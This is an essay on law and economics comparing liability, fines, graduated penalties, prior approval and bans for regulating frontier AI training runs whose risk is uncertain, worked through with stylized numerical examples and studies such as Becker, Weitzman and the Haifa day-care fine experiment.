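# Penalties or bans: regulating dangerous technologies, and frontier AI training, when the consequences are uncertain

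## Penalties, bans and how each deters

Governments control activities that endanger other people mainly through penalties and bans. A penalty charges people or firms for an activity, or for the harm it causes, but lets them decide whether to go ahead. A ban forbids everyone from carrying on the activity on any terms. Most countries use both, even for a single activity. Motorists, for example, pay for the damage they cause and are fined for speeding, but they also need a licence to drive and may not drive drunk, even if they are willing to pay to do so.

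Governments intervene because the people who create a risk often do not bear it. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders to a transaction an externality. The law professor Gabriel Weil applies the idea to artificial intelligence in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When a company sells a product to a customer, the product may injure a third party. The price does not reflect that injury, so the company has reason to take more risk than it would if the injury were its own.

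Concern about such risks has produced rival proposals for frontier training runs, which train AI models at or beyond the capability of the strongest existing ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes official safety standards, enforced either by an authority that could punish non-compliance or by licences for releasing models and perhaps for developing them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rather have courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. He was answering three authors who saw lawsuits as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrived. But his essay *The limits of liability* (2024) concedes that lawsuits alone do not solve public-good problems, where everyone benefits from an effort but nobody has enough reason to pay for it. Proposals made in 2026 go further and would forbid some training outright.

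### The instruments

Liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused. Shavell (2005), an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguishes two versions in his survey *Liability for Accidents*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whenever he causes an accident. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less care than the courts require. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives keeping a pet tiger as another example and would put frontier AI in the same class.

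The choice between strict liability and negligence matters more than it may seem to, although both can lead an injurer to take the same care. Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The best level of care for society, x*, minimizes the total x + p(x)h. A strictly liable injurer pays this whole total himself, so he chooses x*. Under negligence he also chooses x*, provided the courts set their standard there, because spending x* frees him from damages and spending more would gain him nothing.

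Strict liability and negligence have different effects when the injurer decides how much of an activity to carry on, or whether to start. Suppose that proper care costs a firm $1m each time and still leaves an expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do to others) of $4m. Under strict liability, the firm goes ahead only if the activity earns it more than $5m. Under negligence, it goes ahead if the activity earns more than $1m, because a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell offers a possible justification for this gap, which is that courts would find it hard to determine the right amount of an activity. But the gap grows with the expected harm, which makes it a serious defect for the most dangerous technologies. Strict liability also requires less information, because a court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence,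 it must also establish what care was worth taking and what care the injurer took.

A fine is money that an offender pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not harm follows. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a hotel that owes a fine for operating without the sprinklers that safety rules require, even if no fire breaks out.

A graduated penalty rises with the harm, the risk or the seriousness of the violation. The case for it rests on what economists call marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for a dictionary of economics, give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill his victim. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the law gives him no further reason not to kill. Likewise, a factory that faces the maximum penalty for releasing a little of a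 pollutant has no further legal reason not to release a lot. But to leave room for harsher penalties on serious offences, the state may have to set the penalties for lesser offences too low to deter them.

Prior approval forbids an activity until a regulator has examined and allowed it. A restaurant may not open until it passes inspection, and a nuclear power plant may not run without authorization. A ban forbids the activity altogether, and the state enforces it by imposing sanctions or physically preventing the activity.

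### Before or after harm, and whether paying is enough

Two questions sort these instruments. Does the law step in before harm occurs, or only afterwards? And may the developer pay and proceed?

Shavell's 2003 chapter divides legal intervention into three stages: before the act, after the act but regardless of harm, and after harm. Prior approval belongs to the first stage and liability to the last. A fine for missing sprinklers belongs to the second, because the state punishes the act without waiting for a fire. For the choice between penalties and bans, the important distinction is between the second stage and the third, when harm has occurred. A court that acts after harm can treat the accident as evidence of danger, but someone has already suffered it, whereas a regulator who acts before harm must judge for himself how dangerous the activity is.

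*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) is the classic treatment of the freedom to pay and proceed. It distinguishes three ways the state can protect an entitlement, such as a right to silence or to clean air. Under a liability rule, anyone may destroy the entitlement by paying a value that an official body sets, even if the holder would have wanted more. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. If the entitlement is inalienable, the state forbids the sale even when buyer and seller both want it. All three rules can apply to the same object, such as a house. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government may take the house at an official valuation, and the owner cannot validly sell it while drunk.

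A developer who faces only liability is allowed to impose the risk on everyone else and pay damages later. A ban makes the public's protection inalienable, so the developer cannot buy permission, even from people willing to sell it.

A fine can work as either a price or a sanction. The teaching site Living Economics contrasts parking tickets, which many motorists see as the cost of a convenience, with fines for drunk driving, which hardly anyone thinks buy the right to drive drunk. It calls the first kind of payment a price, for doing what the law permits, and the second a sanction, for doing what the law forbids. (The legal economist Robert Cooter used the same terms in the title of his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*.) Every fine is formally a sanction, but whether it works as one depends on its size and on what the state does to people who pay and keep breaking the rule.

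| Instrument | Before or after harm? | May the developer pay and proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After | Yes |
| Negligence | After | Yes, and a careful developer pays nothing |
| Fine | Before | Not in law, but in practice if the fine is small enough |
| Graduated penalty | Either, depending on what raises it | Often at the lower steps, seldom at the top |
| Prior approval | Before | No, unless the regulator agrees |
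| Ban | Before | No |

Prior approval and a ban start from different assumptions, though they look alike in the table. The legal scholar Kaminski points out in *The Developing Law of AI* that a government that chooses to regulate the risks of AI has already made the value judgment that people should develop and use these systems. A regulator who examines applications expects to grant some of them, but a ban carries no such expectation, so its supporters have more to prove.

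### The condition for deterrence

The standard explanation of why these rules would change what a developer does comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from the best other use of his time and resources. Offenders can therefore have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

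For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, the condition is short. Let G be the private gain from the activity, over and above the next best alternative. Let S be the size of the sanction and q the probability that the offender actually suffers it. He refrains when

q × S > G.

The expected sanction is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A $1,000 fine that reaches one offender in ten is an expected sanction of $100, and it will not deter anyone who gains $150 from the offence. A lower chance of punishment therefore calls for a larger sanction, but only up to a point.

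Becker's own version also allows for people who like or dislike risk, and it includes a term for everything else that affects the decision, such as a person's willingness to break the law at all. That term matters for bans, since some firms will obey a ban because it is the law, even when they would expect to profit from breaking it. Nobody knows how many would still obey with billions at stake, and a government would be unwise to rely on it.

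Some evidence supports the basic claim. Becker cites two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, which used data from American states on seven serious crimes. Offences fell as the probability of conviction rose and as punishments grew heavier. The crimes included robbery and car theft. It seems fair to suppose that companies planning investments years ahead calculate at least as carefully as people who commit such crimes, but the studies do not establish this.

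Becker also notes that the size of a punishment depends on its purpose. If deterrence were all that mattered, the state could make conviction nearly certain, with punishments "made to exceed the gain". If the punishment were to fit the crime, the state would set it equal to the harm. Becker thinks neither approach is adequate, because catching and punishing people costs money. But the difference between them is central to the choice between penalties and bans, because a sanction larger than the gain stops everyone, while a payment equal to the harm stops only those who would gain less than others would lose.

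### A training run with an uncertain risk

The following example helps compare the instruments. A developer is considering a frontier training run that is worth $10bn to it and, for simplicity, the same to society. An accident would do $500bn of damage to other people, and its probability is either 1% or 4%. The developer can pay at most $100bn. These numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real model.

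If the risk is 1%, the expected harm is $5bn, so a training run that earns the developer $10bn leaves society $5bn better off, and the government should want it to go ahead. If the risk is 4%, the expected harm is $20bn, so the run leaves society $10bn worse off, and the government should want to stop it. Without a penalty or ban, the developer goes ahead in both cases because it earns $10bn either way.

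Suppose the government bans the run, sets a fine of $6bn for breaking the ban, and collects it every time. The developer trains the model anyway, pays the fine, and keeps $4bn. Although the run is illegal, the developer has in effect bought a permit. If the government raises the fine to $15bn, the developer stops. A ban of this kind therefore deters through Becker's condition, as a penalty does. The prospect of prison for executives adds to the expected punishment in the same calculation. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should use fines as fully as possible before it turns to prison, because a fine only transfers money while prisons consume resources.

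Physical prevention is the exception. If the state cuts off the electricity or locks the data centre, the developer can't train the model, however much it stands to gain. Shavell's chapter points out that fencing a reservoir costs less than paying police to catch polluters, but that preventing bad driving would take a police officer in every car, so governments punish bad drivers instead. Whether prevention costs less than punishment for training runs depends on how many places could host one and how easily the state can find them.

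Unless the government physically prevents training, a ban deters as liability does, through the consequences it attaches to training. Under the ban with the $15bn fine, the developer owes $15bn if it trains the model, whatever the risk. Under strict liability, it owes nothing if all goes well and $500bn if there is an accident. If we ignore the fact that it has only $100bn, its expected payment would be $5bn at a risk of 1% and $20bn at 4%, so it would go ahead in the safer case and stop in the more dangerous one. The ban stops the run in both cases, even though society would be better off if the safer run went ahead. A negligence rule could deter too little, because a developer that had taken all the care the courts require would owe nothing and would go ahead at either risk. This does not show that liability is better in general, since a government that knew the risk could ban only the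 4% run and get the same result as strict liability.

The choice between a penalty and a ban depends on what the government and the developer know and can do. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full, whether they might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. He concluded, in the 1983 working-paper version, that liability suits ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. In the training example, it matters who knows whether the risk is 1% or 4%, whether the developer judges it correctly, how the threat of a $500bn bill affects a company that has $100bn, and how likely the state is to discover a run that breaks the rules. It also matters whether a test or a delay could reveal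 the true risk before anybody has to decide, which is not on Shavell's list.

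## Setting a penalty when everyone knows the risk

Suppose that the developer and the government both know the risk, and that the developer can pay any penalty a court imposes and never escapes one it owes. Real companies and governments seldom meet these conditions, but this case shows the most a penalty can achieve, and so what a ban would have to improve on.

### The 2% line

Let G be the developer's gain from the training run, p the probability of an accident and D the damage to other people. Under strict liability the developer expects to pay p × D, so it goes ahead when

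G > p × D, which is the same as p < G / D.

In the example, G is $10bn and D is $500bn, so the dividing line is a risk of 2%. The 1% run falls below it and the 4% run above it. No official has to set this line, because the developer collects everything society gains from the run and pays for everything other people lose, so its expected profit equals society's expected net benefit.

A government that knew the risk could get developers to make the same decisions as under strict liability by banning only the runs with a risk above 2%, or by charging a fee, before training starts, equal to the expected harm. But strict liability compensates the victims of an accident, while a fee goes to the treasury and a selective ban leaves the victims of a permitted run with nothing.

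When everything is known, a total ban never does better than strict liability, and on the 1% run it does $5bn worse. This result depends on further conditions. Courts must set damages equal to the harm the developer caused. The developer must care only about average outcomes, since a company that fears a 1% chance of a $500bn bill may abandon the safer run as well. The developer's gain must also equal society's. Much of the disagreement about liability and bans is about whether these conditions hold.

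### Two ways to copy a ban

The claim that a heavy enough penalty gives developers "the same incentives" as a ban has two possible meanings, which match the two purposes of punishment that Becker distinguished. A penalty larger than any possible gain deters every activity that a ban would, while a penalty equal to the expected harm deters only those that do more harm than good.

To see the difference, add a third run, with a 4% risk and a value of $30bn to its developer and to society.

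| Training run | Expected harm | Strict liability | $15bn fine for training | Ban that everyone obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, worth $10bn | $5bn | Goes ahead | Stops | Stops |
| 4% risk, worth $10bn | $20bn | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 4% risk, worth $30bn | $20bn | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops |

The $15bn fine has the same effect as a ban until somebody has a training run worth more than $15bn. A government that wants this effect must therefore know the largest gain that anybody could make, or guess on the high side, but it does not need to know the harm. Setting the fine too high has no downside as long as nobody breaks the rule by mistake, because nobody pays it.

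By contrast, a government that wants developers to weigh the harm can ignore their gains, but it has to estimate the harm accurately. If courts awarded only $200bn for a $500bn accident, the dividing line would move from 2% to 5%, and the 4% run worth $10bn would go ahead. If they awarded $1,200bn, the line would fall to about 0.8%, and the 1% run would stop.

### Prices and sanctions

Cooter built a theory on this contrast in a 1984 article. *Readings of Particular Interest* (1985), a round-up of new research in the magazine *Regulation*, summarises his view that lawyers and economists each see only half of the law. Lawyers see commands backed by threats, and overlook how badly officials run an economy by giving orders. To economists, the law is a list of official prices for harming other people, which overlooks that some misbehaviour should not be allowed even for those willing to pay.

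In practice, a sanction differs from strict liability by making a developer's cost jump at the legal limit. Suppose the government forbids runs with a risk above 2% and fines violators $15bn. A developer with a risk of 1.9% owes nothing, while one with a risk of 2.1% owes $15bn. Under strict liability, the same increase in risk raises the expected bill from $9.5bn to $10.5bn.

Cooter predicted from this jump that, because most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people, moderate changes in their size or frequency would affect behavior much less than moving the line between legal and illegal. People who face a price, by contrast, do respond to moderate changes in its size. In the example, a fine of $14bn or $16bn would deter a developer with $10bn to gain just as a fine of $15bn would, but lowering the permitted risk from 2% to 0.5% would stop the safer run.

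The jump also affects how much a developer spends on safety. Suppose another $1bn of safeguards would cut the risk of the safer run from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth $2.5bn to everyone else. A strictly liable developer would buy the safeguards because they save it $2.5bn in expected damages, but a developer that only has to stay below 2% already complies and would keep its $1bn. A fully informed regulator could lower the limit to 0.5%, but it would have to lower it again whenever safeguards improved.

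According to the digest in *Regulation*, Cooter advised officials to choose between a sanction and a price according to which information they can get more easily. They should impose a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and set a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. For example, a town council can be sure that nobody should drive past a school at 100 miles an hour without working out the damage each driver would do, while a court can value a burnt field without knowing how many trains ought to run past it. Cooter classed strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. When officials know everything, as they do here, his advice gives no reason to prefer either.

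He also suggested telling the two apart in doubtful cases by looking at what the penalty depends on. A price usually varies with the harm, regardless of the person's state of mind, while a sanction is usually heavier when the act was intentional or malicious and need not vary with the harm.

### The railroad and the burning field

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses an example to argue for prices in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023). Sparks from a steam train sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. The government could prevent the fires by banning the trains, but that would end the railroad even if it were worth far more than the crops. If the government instead makes the railroad pay for the fires, the railroad can keep running and pass some of the cost on to its customers. If the fires destroy more than the railroad earns, it shuts down, which is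 the best outcome in that case.

In Wentworth's example, the farmer might be able to prevent the fires more cheaply than the railroad by planting clover, which burns less easily. If bargaining cost nothing, it would not matter who was liable, because a liable railroad could pay the farmer to plant clover (this is Coase's theorem). In practice bargaining is expensive, so Wentworth would usually put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For an accident in a training run, that will nearly always be the developer, because outsiders can do little to protect themselves against a model they know nothing about.

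Wentworth's historical evidence is workers' compensation, as described in an essay by Jason Crawford. Employers had to pay a fixed sum for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault. They kept hiring and fitted safety devices to heavy machinery, and accident rates fell. Wentworth gives no figures, and factories were changing in other ways too. But the example shows that an industry can survive strict liability for a common kind of harm.

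He objects strongly to punitive damages, which courts set above the harm done to punish or deter. He considers them equivalent to a ban because they are meant to force a company to change its behavior. His example is the customer who sued McDonald's after spilling hot coffee in her lap. By his account, McDonald's then switched to lukewarm coffee, and people complained about it for years. He thinks that if the award had only matched her injuries, the company would have paid it and kept the coffee hot. He allows one possible exception, for common harms that few victims sue over.

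Punitive damages lower the risk a developer will accept, but they amount to a total ban only when they are large enough to stop every run. In the example, if courts tripled the damages, an accident would cost the developer $1,500bn. The expected bill for the run with a 1% risk would rise to $15bn, and the developer would cancel it even though it benefits society, as Wentworth fears. But the dividing line would fall only to about 0.67%, so a run with a 0.5% risk and an expected bill of $7.5bn would still go ahead.

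One of Wentworth's readers objected that he had failed to distinguish careless users from malicious ones. A manufacturer can design out a common mistake once and spare every user from having to be constantly careful, but a malicious user adapts to each new safeguard and could prevent the harm simply by not attempting it. Wentworth answered that the manufacturer should pay the victims and then sue the culprit. His main case was a gunman who does far more damage than he could ever pay for. If the seller cannot cover the rest, Wentworth said, the product is too dangerous to sell. His version of liability would therefore shut down some businesses, including some that do more good than harm but cannot insure against the largest damages they might owe.

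The same reader pointed out that one extreme event could bankrupt a company whose product was beneficial on average. Another asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing. Estimates of the liability for the deaths alone ranged from about $500m to $37.5bn, depending on the value placed on a life. Wentworth was not persuaded, because aircraft are obviously worth far more to the world than that, and makers who expected such bills would raise their prices and buy insurance. But that argument does not apply to a developer that has $100bn and owes $500bn, and the limit on what it can pay changes its incentives before any accident happens.

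A more damaging reply was that a manufacturer captures only a small part of the value it creates. Suppose a run with a 4% risk has an expected harm of $20bn, and is worth $30bn to society but only $10bn to the developer. Society would come out $10bn ahead, but a developer liable for the expected harm would not go ahead with the run. It could charge its customers more, but some would then buy less. The reader accepted this loss for cars, since fewer cars mean fewer deaths. But making Boeing liable for terrorist attacks would raise air fares and reduce flying without reducing attacks. This problem matters less for accidents that happen only if the run goes ahead. It is serious for liability over misuse, if the malicious user could have done the same damage with another tool.

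Wentworth also suggested that hospitals should be liable whenever a patient dies in their care. A reader worked out what this would mean for a crash victim who will certainly die without treatment and has an 80% chance of surviving with it. If a life is worth $12.5m, the hospital takes on $2.5m of expected liability by admitting her, although it can only improve her chances. Another reader replied that the hospital should be liable only for the difference it makes. That is surely right, so the benchmark needs courts that can distinguish the harm a developer caused from the harm that would have happened anyway.

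### When a small fine makes things worse

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that a penalty that is too small can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or a parking fine of 75.

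Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8.0 late pickups per centre each week. The average rose to 16.4 while the fine was in force. The centres cancelled the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness did not return to its earlier level, and the average over the last four weeks was 18.7. Over the same three periods, the average in the centres without a fine fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then to 8.3.

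Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. The contract did not mention the consequences of coming late, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. Once the fine was introduced, they knew that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour that they should not abuse, until the fine made it a service that they could buy. Both explanations fit the fact that parents kept coming late after the fine was cancelled, since cancelling it restored neither the fear nor the sense of a favour. The second also assumes that people who have learned to treat something as a commodity keep doing so when it is free.

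Under Becker's condition for deterrence, the parents' fear and scruples add to the penalty for breaking the rule, and a fine can weaken them by more than it adds. For example, a developer might expect to gain $10bn from an illegal training run but be as reluctant to break the law as it would be to lose $12bn. It obeys without any fine. If the government then announces a $6bn fine, and the company concludes that this is the price of the run, its reluctance might shrink to the equivalent of $2bn. The total deterrent is now $8bn, less than the expected gain, so the company trains the model. A fine above $10bn would work even if the reluctance disappeared. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise accept that a large enough fine would have made the parents punctual.

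The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. In October 2005 an Econlib blog post quoted the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who had looked into how the researchers collected the data. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk with the teachers.

In response to Rubinstein's criticism, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the exercise in ten centres over 18 weeks. They recorded each family separately and arranged for Rubinstein to telephone the managers. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the centres removed the fine. The largest increases came from families that were already often late. But a commenter on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) noted that the follow-up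 seems never to have got beyond a rough draft.

Online surveys have suggested the opposite. People who read a description of the day-care situation said that a fine would make them late less often, and they went back to their original answers once the fine was removed. What people say they would do is a poor guide to what they actually do, but the surveys are still a reason not to assume that the Haifa finding applies generally.

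A laboratory experiment may explain the conflict. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group faced no fine for this, one faced a low fine, and one faced a fine in proportion to the extra work, with any fine going to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but people who cared about others did worse when there was a fine, and selfish people did better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others complied more.

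If that result carries over to companies, which nobody has shown, a penalty looks more like a purchase when the victim receives the money. That is acceptable under strict liability, which is meant to work as a price. A government that wants a fine to support a ban would do better to keep the money, make the fine large, and add a consequence that the offender cannot pay to avoid, such as losing its licence. People obey some bans without enforcement, such as the smoking ban described in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (Cooter, 2000).

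### Wrongs that should not be for sale

Many people would reject this calculation. A rich man may not break his neighbour's arm and send a cheque, however generous. The neighbour never agreed to the price, and paying does not make the act right. The law treats theft the same way. If a thief owed only the value of what he took, ownership would be only a right to be paid. Calabresi and Melamed therefore extended their analysis of property and liability rules to criminal punishment. On this view, a company that exposes the public to a deadly risk does not meet its obligations to them by offering to pay for the consequences.

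Somebody with enough to gain will pay even a high price, as the developer of the $30bn run does under strict liability. The objector will therefore not be satisfied if an economist replies that a high enough price stops people just as a prohibition does.

A better reply is that some gains should not count. The usual calculation adds up everyone's gains, including those of the person doing the harm. If society refuses to count what an attacker gets out of an assault, nothing offsets the harm, and the same economic reasoning supports a ban backed by a penalty larger than any gain. This reply works well for assault and theft, but it is much harder to apply to a training run, where the gain is largely products that other people want and the harm is a risk that the developer would gladly avoid.

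Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them, yet hardly anyone thinks driving should be illegal. An objector who accepts driving but not the training run must also say how large a risk, or how terrible a harm, justifies banning an activity no matter how much someone would pay to do it. One could coherently hold that no company may impose more than a 0.1% risk of disaster on the public, whatever the benefits. That rule would forbid the 1% run, and its supporters would have to accept losing the $5bn.

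The objection is strongest when the harm is death, because no amount of damages can compensate the person killed. Economists answer that deterrence requires only that the developer pay the full amount, no matter who receives the money. They are right about deterrence, but the objection is also about fairness to the people who die, which a correctly set penalty does not address.

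## Choosing when the regulator does not know the costs or the harm

A government rarely knows what a training run is worth to its developer, and it can only estimate the harm. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, examines whether a regulator in this position does better to charge a fixed price for each unit of a harmful activity or to set a fixed limit on the amount. The regulator must choose before it learns what restraint will cost, and it cannot change its choice for some time.

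If the regulator had full information, the choice between a limit and a price would not matter, because for every limit there is a price that leads firms to the same amount of restraint. Without that information, a regulator that sets a limit knows how much restraint it will get but not what that restraint will cost. If it sets a price instead, it knows the cost of the last unit of restraint, but the total amount depends on firms' costs, which it does not know.

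### Weitzman's formula

Let q be the amount of restraint, such as the tonnes of pollution a factory does not release. Restraint costs the firm C(q) and brings the public benefits B(q), the value of the harm it prevents. The best limit sets q where the regulator expects one more unit of restraint to cost the firm as much as it benefits the public. The best fixed price equals the expected cost of that unit.

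Now suppose that each further unit of restraint turns out to cost more than the regulator expected, by an amount a. A firm under the limit has to deliver the same restraint anyway. A firm that pays a price cuts back its restraint until the last unit again costs no more than the price. This flexibility saves money when restraint is expensive, but it also exposes the public to more harm. Weighing the two and averaging over all the errors the regulator might make gives

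advantage of the price = (σ² / 2C''²) × (B'' + C'').

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of another unit, or the average of a². C'' is the rate at which the cost of another unit rises as the firm does more. B'' is the rate at which the benefit of another unit changes, and it is negative because removing the first tonnes of pollution usually does the most good. The price is better if the result is positive, and the limit is better if it is negative, which depends only on whether C'' is larger than the absolute value of B''.

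Suppose the harm changes steeply, with C'' = 1, B'' = −3 and σ² = 4, and money is measured in millions of dollars. The formula gives (4/2) × (−2) = −4, so the limit is better than the price by $4m. To see why, suppose the regulator's error is +2 or −2, with equal chances. When restraint costs 2 more than expected, a firm facing the price does two units less of it. The flexibility is worth $2m in lower costs, but the steepness of the harm costs the public $6m. When restraint costs 2 less than expected, the firm does two units more restraint, and the net loss is again $4m.

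Now suppose the cost is the steeper of the two, with C'' = 3, B'' = −1 and the same σ². The formula gives (4/18) × 2, or about +0.44, so the price is better by about $440,000. The firm now changes its restraint by only two-thirds of a unit, because costs rise too fast for it to go further, and a change that small makes little difference to the public.

A limit is therefore safer where harm rises steeply past some point. Weitzman gives the example of a river becoming unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Another is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A government that offered a price for each flight might get too few planes, which would be a disaster, or more than it could use. He adds that a price can fail disastrously more often than a limit can. If the cost of restraint hardly rises from one unit to the next, a small mistake in the price produces far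 too much restraint or far too little.

Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because, in this model, it hurts both instruments equally. It is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a limit, though people often assume it is. The exception is when the cost of restraint and its benefit tend to be high together. Firms that face a price then hold back least when holding back would do the most good, which favours a limit. Training runs may well be like this, since the same capabilities can make a model both more valuable and more dangerous.

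### Why a ban does not inherit the result

Weitzman's argument for limits when harm is steep does not necessarily support a ban, which is a limit of zero. He compared the price with the best limit, and he assumed that the best limit allows some of the activity. Suppose that stopping the activity altogether takes three more units of restraint than the best limit. In the case with steep harm, a ban is then $18m worse than the best limit, while the price is $4m worse. A limit set in the wrong place can therefore be worse than a price, even when harm is steep.

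If the best limit is zero, the ban is as good as any limit, but it has no advantage over a price. A fixed price does badly in Weitzman's model because the regulator cannot use it to achieve an intermediate amount. A high enough price can easily reduce the amount to zero, as the $15bn fine did for the training run worth $10bn. So any reason to prefer a ban to a very high price has to come from outside the model, such as developers being unable to pay.

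The possibility that firms will stop completely can strengthen the case for a price. *The Weitzman price corner* (Goodkind and Coggins, 2015) found that when costs are very uncertain, allowing for firms that abate either completely or not at all favours a tax, and can reverse advice to use a limit. In the example with steep harm, the price does better than the limit if complete restraint is only one unit beyond the best limit. The regulator can then raise the price by 1.5 without causing much excess restraint, because a firm that finds restraint cheap cannot do more than stop. On average, the price beats the best limit by $250,000 and the ban by $2.25m.

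Bans still have one practical advantage. Weitzman points out in a footnote that an activity may be hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to check with a pass-or-fail test. Nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. An inspector might likewise find it easier to establish that a training run took place than to work out how dangerous it was.

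### A penalty that follows the harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that a limit outperforms a charge in Weitzman's analysis only because he restricts the regulator to a single price per unit. If each further unit does more harm than the last, the charge per unit can rise too. The firm then weighs its own cost of restraint, which it knows, against a charge that reflects the harm it would do, and chooses the amount a fully informed regulator would have chosen.

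In both numerical cases, a charge that follows the harm is $0.5m better than the best limit. Under this charge, when restraint costs 2 more than expected, the firm reduces its restraint by half a unit, rather than by two units or not at all. The table gives the average gain or loss compared with the best limit, in millions of dollars, again assuming that a ban requires three more units of restraint.

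| Case | Fixed price | Best limit | Charge that follows the harm | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep harm (C'' = 1, B'' = −3) | −4 | 0 | +0.5 | −18 |
| Steep costs (C'' = 3, B'' = −1) | +0.44 | 0 | +0.5 | −18 |

A limit is itself a crude version of such a charge, as Kaplow and Shavell point out. It is equivalent to charging nothing up to the permitted amount and a prohibitively large sum for anything above it. Harm seldom rises that way, and even when it does jump at some level, a charge can be set to jump there too.

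Their argument also covers harm that the government can only estimate. A benevolent dictator who knows the firm's costs but, like everyone else, has to estimate the harm can do no better than minimize the cost of restraint plus the expected harm. A firm that has to pay the expected harm minimizes the same sum without being ordered to. The result will be wrong if the harm differs from what was expected, but no limit based on the same information would do better.

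Weitzman anticipated part of this in 1974, when he acknowledged that there was no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price or a single limit. He considered only these because they are simple and familiar, while a full schedule covering every contingency would be expensive to write and hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell think this exaggerates the difficulty, since ordinary taxpayers can look up their income tax in a table. They seem to be right in the case of one factory and one pollutant.

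The arguments for a charge are less convincing when several firms contribute to the same harm. The right charge for one more unit from a firm then depends on how much all the others are doing, which the firm may not learn until later. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to estimate this well after a few rounds, much as firms predict next week's prices for materials. The government can also adjust the charge, because firms' responses to it reveal their costs in a way that compliance with a fixed limit does not. But trial and error is little help if the first serious error could be a catastrophe.

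### What the regulator must know

To charge for expected harm, the government has to estimate it. Suppose it thinks a training run is equally likely to have a 1% or a 4% risk of causing a $500bn accident. The average risk is 2.5%, so the right fee is $12.5bn. A developer whose run is worth $10bn gives it up, while one whose run is worth $30bn pays the fee and goes ahead. A ban stops both runs, and stopping the $30bn run costs society $17.5bn on average.

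If the developer knows the true risk, strict liability does better still, because it does not rely on the government's guess. It lets the $10bn run go ahead when the risk is 1%, which gains society $5bn that the fee would have lost. This may help explain why governments seldom tax risky activities other than pollution. Shavell's *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* attributes the rarity of such taxes partly to the difficulty of making them reflect everything that affects the expected harm.

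In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call estimates of the risk from frontier AI "still highly unreliable". Other industries set numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules, for instance, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to define such limits too, but to base their decisions for now mainly on what a model can do, which is easier to test.

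They also warn that companies may produce artificially low estimates of risk. A fee based on the estimate would make this worse. In the training example, a developer that persuades the regulator that its risk is 1% rather than 4% cuts its fee from $20bn to $5bn, so it could profitably spend billions on persuading the regulator. A selective ban creates a similar incentive, because a developer that gets its estimate below the legal limit can go ahead. A total ban avoids the problem by ignoring the estimate, so it also stops runs that are safe.

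### Catastrophes in the tail

Kaplow and Shavell's argument assumes that somebody can calculate the expected harm, which may not be possible for the worst disasters. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that extreme outcomes can dominate the calculation even though they are very unlikely.

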